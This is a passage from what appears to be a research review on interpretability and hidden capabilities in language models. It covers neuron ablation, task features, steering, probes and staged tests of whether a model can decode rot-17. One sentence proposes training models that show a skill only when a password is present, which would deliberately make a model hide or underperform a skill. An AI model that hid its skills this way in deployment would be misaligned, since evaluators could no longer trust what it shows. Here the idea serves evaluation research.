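| Mapping characters | None for letters, weak for whole words | Look for a layer where activity for the cipher letter gives way to activity for the plain one |
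| Assembling words | English readouts while a model writes rot-13 | Take the same readouts while a model reads someone else's rot-13 |

Tokenisation would make the third test harder. "Stay" and "Spay" differ by one letter, and so do their rot-13 versions, "Fgnl" and "Fcnl". But a tokeniser might split "Fgnl" into "F" and "gnl", and "Fcnl" into "Fc" and "nl". Patching between them would then change the token boundaries as well as the letter. Researchers could look for pairs that split in the same way, or train a small model that reads one character at a time. The small model would be easier to study, but studying it wouldn't explain how a larger model gets letters out of tokens.

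## How narrow is the routine that a prompt switches on?

If the prompt "decode this rot-13 message" switches on a routine, that routine might handle rot-13 alone, any shift cipher, or any task that involves the letters of a word. Test scores can't always distinguish these possibilities, because a model may fail on rot-12 when it lacks only one small part of what it needs. Researchers can instead test the parts. A part is narrow if changing it affects the target skill much more than other skills.

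The result depends on which other skills they test. Suppose they have found 50 neurons (single units of the feed-forward layers) that seem to carry rot-13 decoding. They ablate these neurons by fixing each at its average activity, then run five tasks. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
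| Antonyms | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Capitals of countries | 95% | 94% | 1 |
| Adding two numbers | 90% | 87% | 3 |
| Spelling a word letter by letter | 95% | 40% | 55 |

The neurons look much less narrow when the last row, spelling, is included. Rot-13 lost 60 points, which is 58 more than the average for the other three tasks but only 5 more than spelling. The neurons probably help to get letters out of tokens, which other tasks need as well as decoding. Averaging all four comparison tasks would hide this, because the gap would still be about 45. Barez and colleagues' ratio (the target's share of all the points lost) shows it better, falling from 0.91 to 0.50 when spelling is added. But comparing the target skill with its closest relative is more informative than any average.

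Rot-12 is a less useful comparison than it looks, because a model that decodes only 2% of rot-12 messages can't lose more than two percentage points of accuracy. The neurons would therefore look irrelevant to rot-12 even if the model used them. Letting the model write out its steps would raise the starting accuracy, but the model might then use a different routine.

The target skill could also simply be fragile. If rot-13 loses 60 points whenever someone removes 50 important neurons, whichever task they came from, the table doesn't show that these 50 are special. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, guard against this with a measure they call the specificity gap:

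gap for task A = drop on A without A's own circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit.

### Whole components or single neurons

Li and Subramani measured the gap on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. They used two methods to estimate how much each unit contributes to an answer, and took the top 10% of units for each prompt as its circuit. The units in at least half of a task's prompts made up the task's circuit, which they then set to zero:

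| Units | Specificity gap, by method | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 89% and 78% |
| Single neurons | 29.4 and 26.8 points | 4% and 5% |

When circuits were made of whole components, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but two prompts for the same task shared few neurons. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them. Their six tasks are mostly very different from each other, so even the neurons passed only the easy version of the test, which leaves out the spelling row.

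Removing a head that serves many tasks, as function-vector heads do, damages all of them, even if its output is specific to each task. Heads may therefore still carry task-specific information despite the result for whole components.

### One request in three languages

Researchers can also swap one part of a model for another, rather than removing it, and see what changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used an attribution graph to trace how it produced each answer.

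The three graphs had the same overall structure. One group of features represented the operation (find the opposite), another the word, and a third the language. The researchers then replaced each group with features from a different prompt:

| Part | Where its features are active | Replacement | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | "Synonym" for "antonym" | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
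| Word | Early layers, on "small", "petit" or "小" | "Hot" for "small" | An opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The synonym features and the "hot" features both came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. The prompt therefore combines a request for an antonym with a word and a language, each of which the model can use in other combinations. It doesn't switch on a separate routine for French antonyms. Consistent with this, *Sharing Matters*, a 2024 study of other models, reports that switching off neurons shared across languages did more damage than switching off more specialised ones.

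Some parts of the routine depend on the language. In Haiku, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. English is also a kind of default, because the features for "large" promote the English word more directly than the French or Chinese words.

The swaps are good evidence that the antonym features work across languages, but weaker evidence that they are specific to antonyms. Lindsey and colleagues didn't remove the features and test the model on a range of other tasks. The antonym and synonym features also respond to partly similar activity, although they lead to opposite answers. And swapping the operation changed the answer only when the synonym features were set to about four times their normal strength, well outside the model's ordinary range.

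The largest gap is in explaining how the model gets from "small" to "large". The antonym features seem to cause this step by changing where attention heads attend, which attribution graphs don't explain because they hold attention fixed. So the study shows that the request for an antonym is separable from the word "small", but not whether the mechanism that finds the opposite serves only antonyms. The same mechanism might retrieve any word related to "small", with the antonym features selecting among the results, much as lexical task heads seem to influence retrieval heads.

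These are also selected cases. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming they are typical.

### Addition where nobody asked for a sum

For "calc: 36+59=", Haiku follows two paths at once. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other handles the last digits, and contains a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. This feature works like one entry in a memorised addition table and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

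The same feature was active in texts that never ask for a sum. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6, the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted an end at minute 45. In a list of references, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, the year is

1959 + 36 = 1995,

which again adds a 9 and a 6. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The arithmetic feature therefore affected the citation and wasn't just active by coincidence.

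A model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. On "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer "9" but also passed the 9 on to the features that produced the correct answer, 27.

The lookup feature covers only two final digits, but it works in tables, citations and code. This makes comparison tasks harder to choose, because a researcher testing whether an addition circuit is specific might include subtraction and multiplication but would be unlikely to think of academic references. The feature's narrowness may also help explain why so few of Li and Subramani's neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. If each addition problem uses a few entries from the lookup table, 36 + 59 and 21 + 13 will share few entries even though both are addition.

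Lindsey and colleagues do not establish how the model recognises that a journal's volume number calls for addition. No task prompt in the citation names the operation, so a word like "sum" may be only one of many cues that lead to the same arithmetic.

### A feature for functions that add

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found something closer to a request for addition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and one of the features responded to the names of functions that add. The feature was active on "bar" in a program where "bar" returned x + y, but not when "bar" returned x * y. It was also active on "bar" when "bar" only called another function that added.

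The researchers then gave the model a function that multiplied two numbers and asked what the program would print for the inputs 1 and 2. Normally the model answered 2. When they fixed the addition feature at five times the highest value it had reached in ordinary text, the model answered 3. It described the function as returning the sum of its inputs, although the code multiplied them.

The explanation matters because a model could produce a 3 for many reasons. Here the feature seems to have changed which operation the model attributed to the function, and the rest of the model then applied that operation to 1 and 2. Templeton and colleagues compare the feature to a function vector. The feature represents the task, whereas the 6-and-9 feature in Haiku is part of carrying one out.

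The feature distinguishes adding from multiplying, so it is narrower than "arithmetic in code". But the evidence is one example at an extreme setting. It shows that the feature can make the model add, but not that the model needs the feature to add. It also doesn't show whether the feature matters for sums outside code.

### Skill neurons and grafted skills

Researchers looked for dedicated parts of language models before they had features or function vectors. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in masked words. For each of seven classification tasks, they trained a soft prompt, a few artificial token vectors placed before the input, without changing the model's weights. They then treated each neuron as a classifier that predicted one label if its activity on the soft prompt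 was above its average and the other label otherwise.

On film reviews from IMDB, the best single neuron predicted sentiment with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for the whole model. Adding random noise to the top neurons lowered accuracy much more than adding it to random neurons. But the neurons were only moderately narrow. Noise in the top neurons for film reviews also hurt sentiment classification of tweets, while noise in the top neurons for other types of task did less harm.

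Calling these "skill neurons" is a little misleading. The method selects neurons that encode the answer, such as one that is active for good reviews and quiet for bad ones. Disturbing such a neuron makes the model worse at the task, but this may reveal little about how the model identifies sentiment as the thing to judge. The paper introducing the method also notes that its tests covered only one model, in English, on classification tasks.

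Later work extended the idea and exposed its weaknesses. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) reported that switching off 10% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B, identified as specific to a task, greatly reduced performance. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a more general version of the method to open-ended text and arithmetic. One neuron in their multiplication task responded to questions where the last digit was enough to identify the right option. Someone who saw only its correlation with success might have called it a multiplication neuron. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as correlational and leave causal tests to others.

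A second line of work looked for skills in the weights. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared RoBERTa-base before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They searched for a small set of weights to "graft" from the fine-tuned model onto the original:

grafted weights = m × fine-tuned weights + (1 − m) × original weights,

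where m is 1 for the weights in the set and 0 for all others. About 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500 numbers, were enough to keep at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. When the researchers trained one model on eight tasks together, the sets for different tasks hardly overlapped, and each graft helped mainly its own task and close relatives.

This looks like strong evidence for dedicated routines, but 8,500 numbers can't contain everything needed to understand a film review. The original model already had most of that, and the graft holds only what fine-tuning added. It could work much as a prompt does, by directing abilities that were already there. The result also depended on the training method. With AdamW, a very common one, a model trained on a single task had no such small set unless the researchers penalised changes to the weights. (Training on several tasks at once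 brought the small sets back.)

*Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) later gave more direct control over the size of the set, with similar results on language tasks. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) merged the weight changes from several tasks and still recovered each task's full performance by selecting the right subset. So the changes for different tasks can stay separable in a merged model, though they overlap in places. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) found that fine-tuning for maths, code and precise instruction-following relied on nearly the same few inputs to the first layer's attention, while the changes in other layers differed more.

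### Adding a persona to a task

A prompt often does more than name a task. "As a senior software engineer, review this design" also assigns a persona, and if the task representation is a reusable part, it should stay much the same whoever the model is supposed to be. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested this in small Gemma and Qwen models. For each combination, Xu ran four prompts, with and without the persona and with and without the task, using "a thoughtful person" and a request for advice as neutral stand-ins. If h is the residual stream at one position, then

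h(both) = h(neither) + P + T + I,

where P is the change from adding only the persona, T the change from adding only the task, and I whatever is left over. If I is zero, the task adds the same vector with any persona.

Xu replaced the real state with the sum of the first three terms and measured how much the model's predictions for the next ten tokens changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. At the last token of the prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the median change was 0.0004 in layer 6, 0.033 in layer 10, 0.37 in layer 14 and 1.37 in layer 18. Simple addition therefore works well in the early and middle layers but poorly in later ones, perhaps because the later layers are already composing an answer that depends on both. The leftover I could be large even where the replacement barely changed the predictions, so the task's contribution isn't strictly constant, but its variation there has little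 effect on the next few tokens.

The low numbers in early layers may flatter the theory. The persona and the task were still in the prompt, and later layers could read them again through attention, so an imperfect replacement at one position might do little damage. A further test on 24 combinations makes this a serious concern. Xu counted the answers that contained a word typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer:

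| Condition | Answers with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 16 of 24 |
| State replaced with the sum, layer 14 | 14 of 24 |
| Persona's effect subtracted from the state, layer 14 | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

The sum preserved the persona, but so did removing the persona's effect, so the model must have got most of its persona from the text itself. When Xu removed that text and inserted the sum, the distance from the full prompt's predictions fell only slightly, from 3.05 to 2.84. Even inserting the true state from the full prompt reduced it only to 2.64.

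The effects of a task vector and a persona vector can add up near the start of an answer, but one vector at one position can't replace a persona over a longer text. Xu's tasks were open-ended, such as reviewing a plan or writing a haiku. A task with one right answer, such as decoding a string while speaking as a pirate, would be a harder test of whether the persona leaves the skill intact.

### Dedicated routines or shared parts?

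If every skill had its own routine, removing one task's neurons would spare even the closest related tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested this on a large scale, with 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They took the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, replaced their activity with activity from a version of the problem that had a different answer, and tested each of the other 45 tasks:

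| Source of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The damage extended to related tasks but mostly not to tasks outside the domain. Some of this is unsurprising, since some of the related tasks were the same arithmetic in another format. But neurons for arithmetic also overlapped more with those for computer code than with those for physical reasoning. Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. GPT-2 recognises the same words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, and it showed only the split between language and everything else.

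How narrow the routine is varies by model and skill. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) suppressed the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks. In three models, this mainly hurt the task the neurons were selected for. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, it reduced performance on nearly every task to almost zero, although only about 6% of the selected neurons were common to all seven. A few shared neurons may be enough to disrupt every task. That would fit the report in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) that task neurons look more specific when the shared ones are excluded, though excluding them makes some of that specificity true by construction. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), components for facts about countries were quite specific, but removing components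 for changing verb forms also lowered accuracy on other tasks, in some cases to between 62% and 73%.

The evidence suggests that the routine is narrow mostly in small parts, and that much of it is shared with other tasks. The antonym request, the feature for functions that add, and the entry for 6 and 9 each have a fairly specific job. But they work with representations of words, numbers and languages that many other tasks also use, and the 6-and-9 entry is itself used in many tasks. Han and colleagues' domains suggest that related skills share much more with each other than skills across the whole model do.

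Different ciphers probably share the parts of the routine that extract letters from tokens and assemble letters into words. A learned correspondence such as F to S would be useful for rot-13 and little else, so a model could have nearly everything it needs for rot-12 and still fail at it. This extrapolates from the results on antonyms and sums, since none of these studies removed or swapped the parts of a decoding routine.

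## Can one predict which skills a prompt will unlock?

When a model fails to decode a rot-17 message, it may have no routine for that shift, or it may have one that the prompt didn't bring up. A better prompt would help only in the second case. Predicting what a prompt will unlock therefore means working out which of four states a skill is in:

| State of the skill | What would make the model show it |
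|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing, unless someone teaches it |
| Present, within reach of ordinary prompts | "Decode this rot-17 message" |
| Present, within reach of unusual prompts only | A wording, format or context that few people would try |
| Present, out of reach of any known prompt | Changing the model's activations, or training it further |

Whether a skill counts as present in a model depends partly on how one describes the skill. When GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, for instance, its ability to do so directly was nearly absent at most shifts, while its ability to do so with written steps was present but unreliable.

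A failed prompt says little about three of these states. Suppose an evaluator starts with the beliefs in the first row below, and an ordinary prompt fails 5% of the time even when the skill is within its reach. **The numbers are invented.**

| | Absent | Ordinary prompts | Unusual prompts | Intervention or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| After one failure | 65% | 3% | 16% | 16% |

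The failure nearly rules out the second state. The other three states all lead to failure, so their relative odds stay the same, and absence is still twice as likely as the last two states combined. Repeating similar prompts doesn't help distinguish these three states, because they all lead to the same result every time.

Further training tests for a skill more thoroughly than prompting does, but it also changes the weights, so it may teach the skill instead of revealing it. Four models failed to reason legibly in rot-13 when prompted. A related model succeeded after further training, but it may not have had the skill beforehand.

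### Skills that intervention reaches first

The clearest evidence for unreached skills comes from small image generators. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. To see when the models became able to draw them, the researchers tested copies saved at different points in training, using three methods:

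| Method | What it changes | When it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Nothing | After about 8,000 training steps in some runs, not at all in others |
| Exaggerated prompt | Makes the requested colour bluer than in training | After about 6,000 steps in all five runs |
| Intervention | Strengthens the internal component for a concept such as "blue" | After about 6,000 steps in all five runs |

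None of the methods worked before about 6,000 steps, so the skill seems to have been absent at first. It then seems to have been present, but ordinary prompts elicited it only later, and only in some runs. The exaggerated prompt worked as early as the intervention did, so this hidden skill belonged to the third state as much as the fourth.

Park and colleagues also took the prompt-processing module from a fully trained model and put it into copies saved earlier in training. Ordinary prompts that worked in the final model then worked in the earlier copies too, starting from about the point in training where the other two methods had begun to succeed. This suggests that the later training mostly connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

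The gap can last much longer on more realistic pictures. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a model had to generate women wearing hats, a combination missing from its training data. Intervention began to work at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still failed after two million.

These skills combine familiar properties in a new way. The closest equivalent for ciphers would be a model that can shift letters and can represent the number 17, but doesn't combine the two when a prompt asks for rot-17. Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general have hidden capabilities of this kind, but acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple artificial data.

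### How much steering recovers in language models

The best evidence from language models concerns reasoning. Developers make "thinking models" by training existing language models further to reason at length before answering. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a thinking model's advantage they could reproduce by steering the base model it came from.

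They first used sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model produce that kind of step. They then ran the two models side by side. Where both predicted the same next token, the hybrid simply wrote it. Where they disagreed, the thinking model's activity determined the category, and the researchers added the corresponding vector to the base model, which chose the token. They measured success as

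share of the gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base).

Here are the results for two thinking models made from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MATH500 is a harder set.

| Further training | Test | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
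| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Imitation of another model | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Imitation of another model | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own good answers, while imitation trains it on another model's written reasoning. Across three tests, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models with reinforcement learning and about 8% for the four trained only by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for imitation, but this figure seems to include a model that had both kinds of training.

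Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. If so, success after reinforcement learning is better evidence of an existing skill than success after imitation. The claim about reinforcement learning has good support, because the researchers steered only 5–12% of tokens and recovered much less when they chose the categories at random. The claim about imitation is less certain because, as they acknowledge, recovery may be low there because their vectors failed to capture what the base model could do.

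An evaluator also could not have used this method to discover the skill in advance, because the hybrid needs the finished thinking model to determine when to steer and in which direction, and the vectors are trained on the thinking model's output. The experiment shows in retrospect that the base model had many of the necessary parts.

### A signal that gets lost before the output

A skill can also leave traces inside a model that rarely appear in its answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could detect interference with its own activity. They added a vector for a concept, such as "love", to the middle layers while the model processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector before asking the model whether anyone had injected a thought, so it could detect the injection only through the activity it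 had stored from the earlier text.

With no further explanation in the prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Telling those rates apart by sampling would take tens of thousands of answers per condition. The signal was much stronger in the logit lens, where the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

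Prompting could bring some of this signal into the output. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Across 24 prompts, accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 84%. The best prompt combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" with meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Both results would have been hard to predict.

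The vague question may be easier partly because it doesn't require the model to detect that anyone interfered. The model could answer correctly just because the concept is still active, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge. When a new wording succeeds, it may have activated the same skill or replaced the task with an easier one, so evaluators need to check which.

Other results make a general disturbance less likely. The injection hardly changed the answers to factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, but it shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Under the best prompt for identifying concepts, the model's activity contained about half the information needed to tell which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, though the model never identified cats or bread. Pearson-Vogel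 and colleagues say only that other capabilities could be hidden this way, not that this is likely or common.

### When the intervention already contains the answer

An intervention can make a model look more capable than it is. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) gave two small models questions from 25 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B got 46% right when it had to answer directly and 69% with written reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B got 52% right when it had to answer directly and 77% with written reasoning.

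The researchers then copied states from each chain of reasoning, one at a time, into the direct prompt and checked which ones led to the correct answer. They used the successful and unsuccessful states to build a direction for each question. Turning the last state of the direct prompt towards that direction raised accuracy to 85% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. It also produced the right answer to most of the questions the models had got wrong both with and without reasoning.

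However, the method needs the correct answer to decide which states count as successful. On a yes-or-no question where "yes" is right, any state that pushes the model towards "yes" qualifies. The intervention is also near the end of the model, at layer 29 of 32 in Llama, where the activity may already contain much of the answer. These problems can't explain all the results, because on GSM8K Llama wrote out short calculations after the intervention, using 39 tokens on average instead of 179. But when answers are short, it is hard to tell whether the intervention activated a skill that the prompt hadn't reached or pushed the model towards an answer that the researchers helped to select.

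The directions also haven't been useful for prediction so far. Averaging them across a task's questions produced no improvement, even on the questions they came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt, but this didn't help either.

Unlocking a skill by steering a model's activations doesn't show that a prompt could unlock it too. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under fairly general assumptions that a steered state almost surely matches no state that a prompt can produce. The intuition is that a model accepts a limited number of tokens, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of those points will almost never land exactly on another.

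But the proof only rules out an exact match inside the model. Some prompt might still lead to the same answer, because two different internal states can produce the same text. A skill that researchers have reached only by steering may therefore belong to the third state or the fourth, and Mishra and colleagues are right to warn against assuming that prompts can reproduce it.

### Forecasting success from the question

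Another approach is to forecast from a model's activity whether it will succeed. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the activation h at the end of each question, before the model had written anything, and then checked the model's answer. The probe is the difference between two averages:

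w = average h before correct answers − average h before wrong answers.

A new question gets a high score if its activation lies far along w. The researchers evaluated the forecasts with AUROC, which is the probability that a question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

They trained the probe on general trivia and tested it on other kinds of question. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with the model's own stated confidence and with a classifier that saw only the text of the question:

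| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probe transferred well between factual topics. On simple arithmetic, it did much better than chance, but asking the model for its confidence worked better. On GSM8K, the probe was useless for this model and reached at most 0.60 for the other five, possibly because success on a longer problem depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet. Success at decoding a string letter by letter might be hard to predict for the same reason.

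Forecasts can do better when the training and test questions come from the same source. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 on 444 programming tasks for a probe using activity from before the model wrote any code, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. Length is a weak comparison, though, because a probe could also score well by detecting how difficult a task looks.

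Forecasts from internal activity can lose most of their advantage when compared with a stronger baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity in small models improved forecasts of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best forecast from features of the prompt, and did slightly worse on obscure questions. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, so the model need not represent correctness.

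*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made its forecasts a little later, after the model had written 48 tokens of reasoning but before it had stated an answer. A probe on the model's internal activity scored 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text. But a language model fine-tuned to make the same forecast from the visible text did at least as well as the probe. So a good reader may be able to get all the useful information in the internal activity from the text alone.

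A more basic problem is that these probes cannot reveal a hidden skill if their training prompts never activate it. The probes learn from whether a model succeeds with one kind of prompt, so every training example for that skill is a failure. An accurate probe would then predict more failures, just as it would for a skill the model lacks.

### Knowing which skill a question needs

A model's activity may show which skill a question requires, even when its output doesn't. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests that might require tools. They classified each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes something in the world. For example, looking up a footballer's current club needs outside information but no calculation, while finding this month's largest bill and paying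 it involves all three.

They trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others. An answer counted only if all three labels were right:

| Method | Correct on all three labels |
|---|---|
| Probes on four models' activity | 92–95% |
| Classifiers that saw only the text | 83–86% |
| The models' own classifications | 54–69% |

Choo and colleagues call the requirements "structured but silent" because the models encode them more reliably than they state them. This may be true, but the comparison favours the probes, which learned from 1,600 labelled examples, while the models got a description of the categories and four examples. Even classifiers that used only the text, and not the models' activity, beat the models by a wide margin, so much of the gap could come from learning how the researchers draw the boundaries between categories.

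Results on 220 misleading requests are better evidence that the model's activity adds information beyond the request's text. One request gave the contents of a report called "Current Stock" and asked how many cables it listed. The title suggests a need for live data, but the answer is in the request. The probes were right on 58–62% of the misleading requests, compared with 36–39% for the text-only classifiers.

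Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only which skill a prompt requires, not whether the model has it. A model can recognise that a message is in rot-17 but be unable to decode it. Conversely, DeepSeek-R1 could carry out several ciphers that it had failed to recognise. Choo and colleagues note that all their categories appeared in training and that they didn't test whether models use this information when choosing a tool.

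Other candidate predictors have similar gaps. For example, Yang and colleagues found that the strength of lexical task heads rose with accuracy on most of the tasks they studied, but they found this relationship using results they already had.

### A fair test of prediction

Most of these forecasts are about new questions within a familiar skill. To test whether anyone can predict which *skills* a prompt will unlock, researchers would have to count each skill as one test case. A thousand rot-17 messages measure one skill precisely, but they would still count as a single test case for the predictor.

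Researchers should choose the predictor, its threshold and the definition of success before they collect the results. Otherwise, a model with 80 layers gives them many places to look for a predictor, and one of them will probably match the results by luck. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* is a good example, because it fixed the detector and every threshold before generating any data.

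Tests of a predictor should also hold out entire skills and sets of wordings from its training data. If "decode" appears in every successful training prompt, the predictor may forecast success for any prompt containing that word. Testing it on "What does this say?" or on a request to decode a cipher that the model can't solve would expose this.

The predictor then has to beat cheaper methods. One is output confidence, such as the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. This might work badly for ciphers, since a model that replaces a message with a familiar English sentence may be quite confident in it. Another is to try a few prompts. If a model decodes a share p of messages, the probability of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

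1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

The chance of at least one success in ten trials is 99.9% when p, the chance of success on each trial, is 0.5, roughly GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13. It is 18% when p is 0.02, its accuracy on rot-2. Counting the successes would separate the two even more clearly. Ten trial prompts give a good forecast for a skill that ordinary prompts can elicit, without access to the model's activations.

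An internal predictor would be most useful when every trial prompt fails. A test of it must therefore include some skills that the model is known to have but that ordinary prompts don't elicit. Researchers can create this situation by training a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. These models may hide skills differently from ordinary models, so success on them would be encouraging but not conclusive.

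### Applying the test to a rare cipher

Suppose researchers want to predict whether an open model can decode rot-17. They could train a predictor on many small text operations, such as reversing words, Morse code and alphabetical sorting, and hold back all the shift ciphers. Training it on shift ciphers alone would work poorly, because a model may succeed at only a few of them, as GPT-4 did, which leaves the predictor little to learn from.

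Researchers would write down a forecast for each cipher shift before testing any of them. The test messages should include random strings as well as English. Researchers should compare their forecasts with predictions based on confidence, trial prompts, and how common each cipher is on the web. That last measure already predicts quite well which shifts a model can decode directly.

The researchers would then test rot-17 in four stages, moving to the next one if the model still fails:

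| Stage | First success at this stage suggests | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests in several wordings | The skill is within ordinary reach | On English text, the model may be guessing |
| Unusual prompts, such as letter-by-letter instructions | Ordinary prompts miss the skill | The instructions may have taught the procedure |
| Intervention on the model's activity | No tested prompt reaches the skill | The inserted activity may contain the answer |
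| Training on shifts other than 17 | The model had most of what it needed | The training may have taught the general rule |

A prediction should specify whether it is about the model having a skill or about a prompt activating it. If a model failed to decode rot-17 when simply asked but succeeded with letter-by-letter instructions, the prediction "The model can't decode rot-17" would be right about ordinary requests but wrong about whether the model has the skill.

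Researchers need a successful run to copy activity from, and they won't have one if the model never decodes rot-17. They could instead replace the letters with numbers from 0 to 25, a form in which GPT-4 handled shifts almost perfectly. If the open model does too, they could average the relevant heads' activity over many number sequences, so that it contains little about any particular answer, and insert the average while the model reads a new message in letters. They could also insert activity from shift 16 to check that the effect is specific. If the model then decodes with a shift of 16, the inserted activity specifies the number of places to shift, and the model can apply it to letters.

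The final stage excludes rot-17 because training on it directly could simply teach the model that cipher. Some ambiguity remains, since a model could learn a general rule from the other 24 shifts. Comparing models after different amounts of training would help. If 20 examples are enough, the model probably had most of the routine already, and if it needs 50,000, the training more likely taught it the skill, though there is no sharp boundary between the two cases.

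### What a negative result supports

A well-run negative test does support a limited conclusion. If a model fails on all n independent attempts, its true success rate with that kind of prompt and message is probably low. With 95% confidence, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

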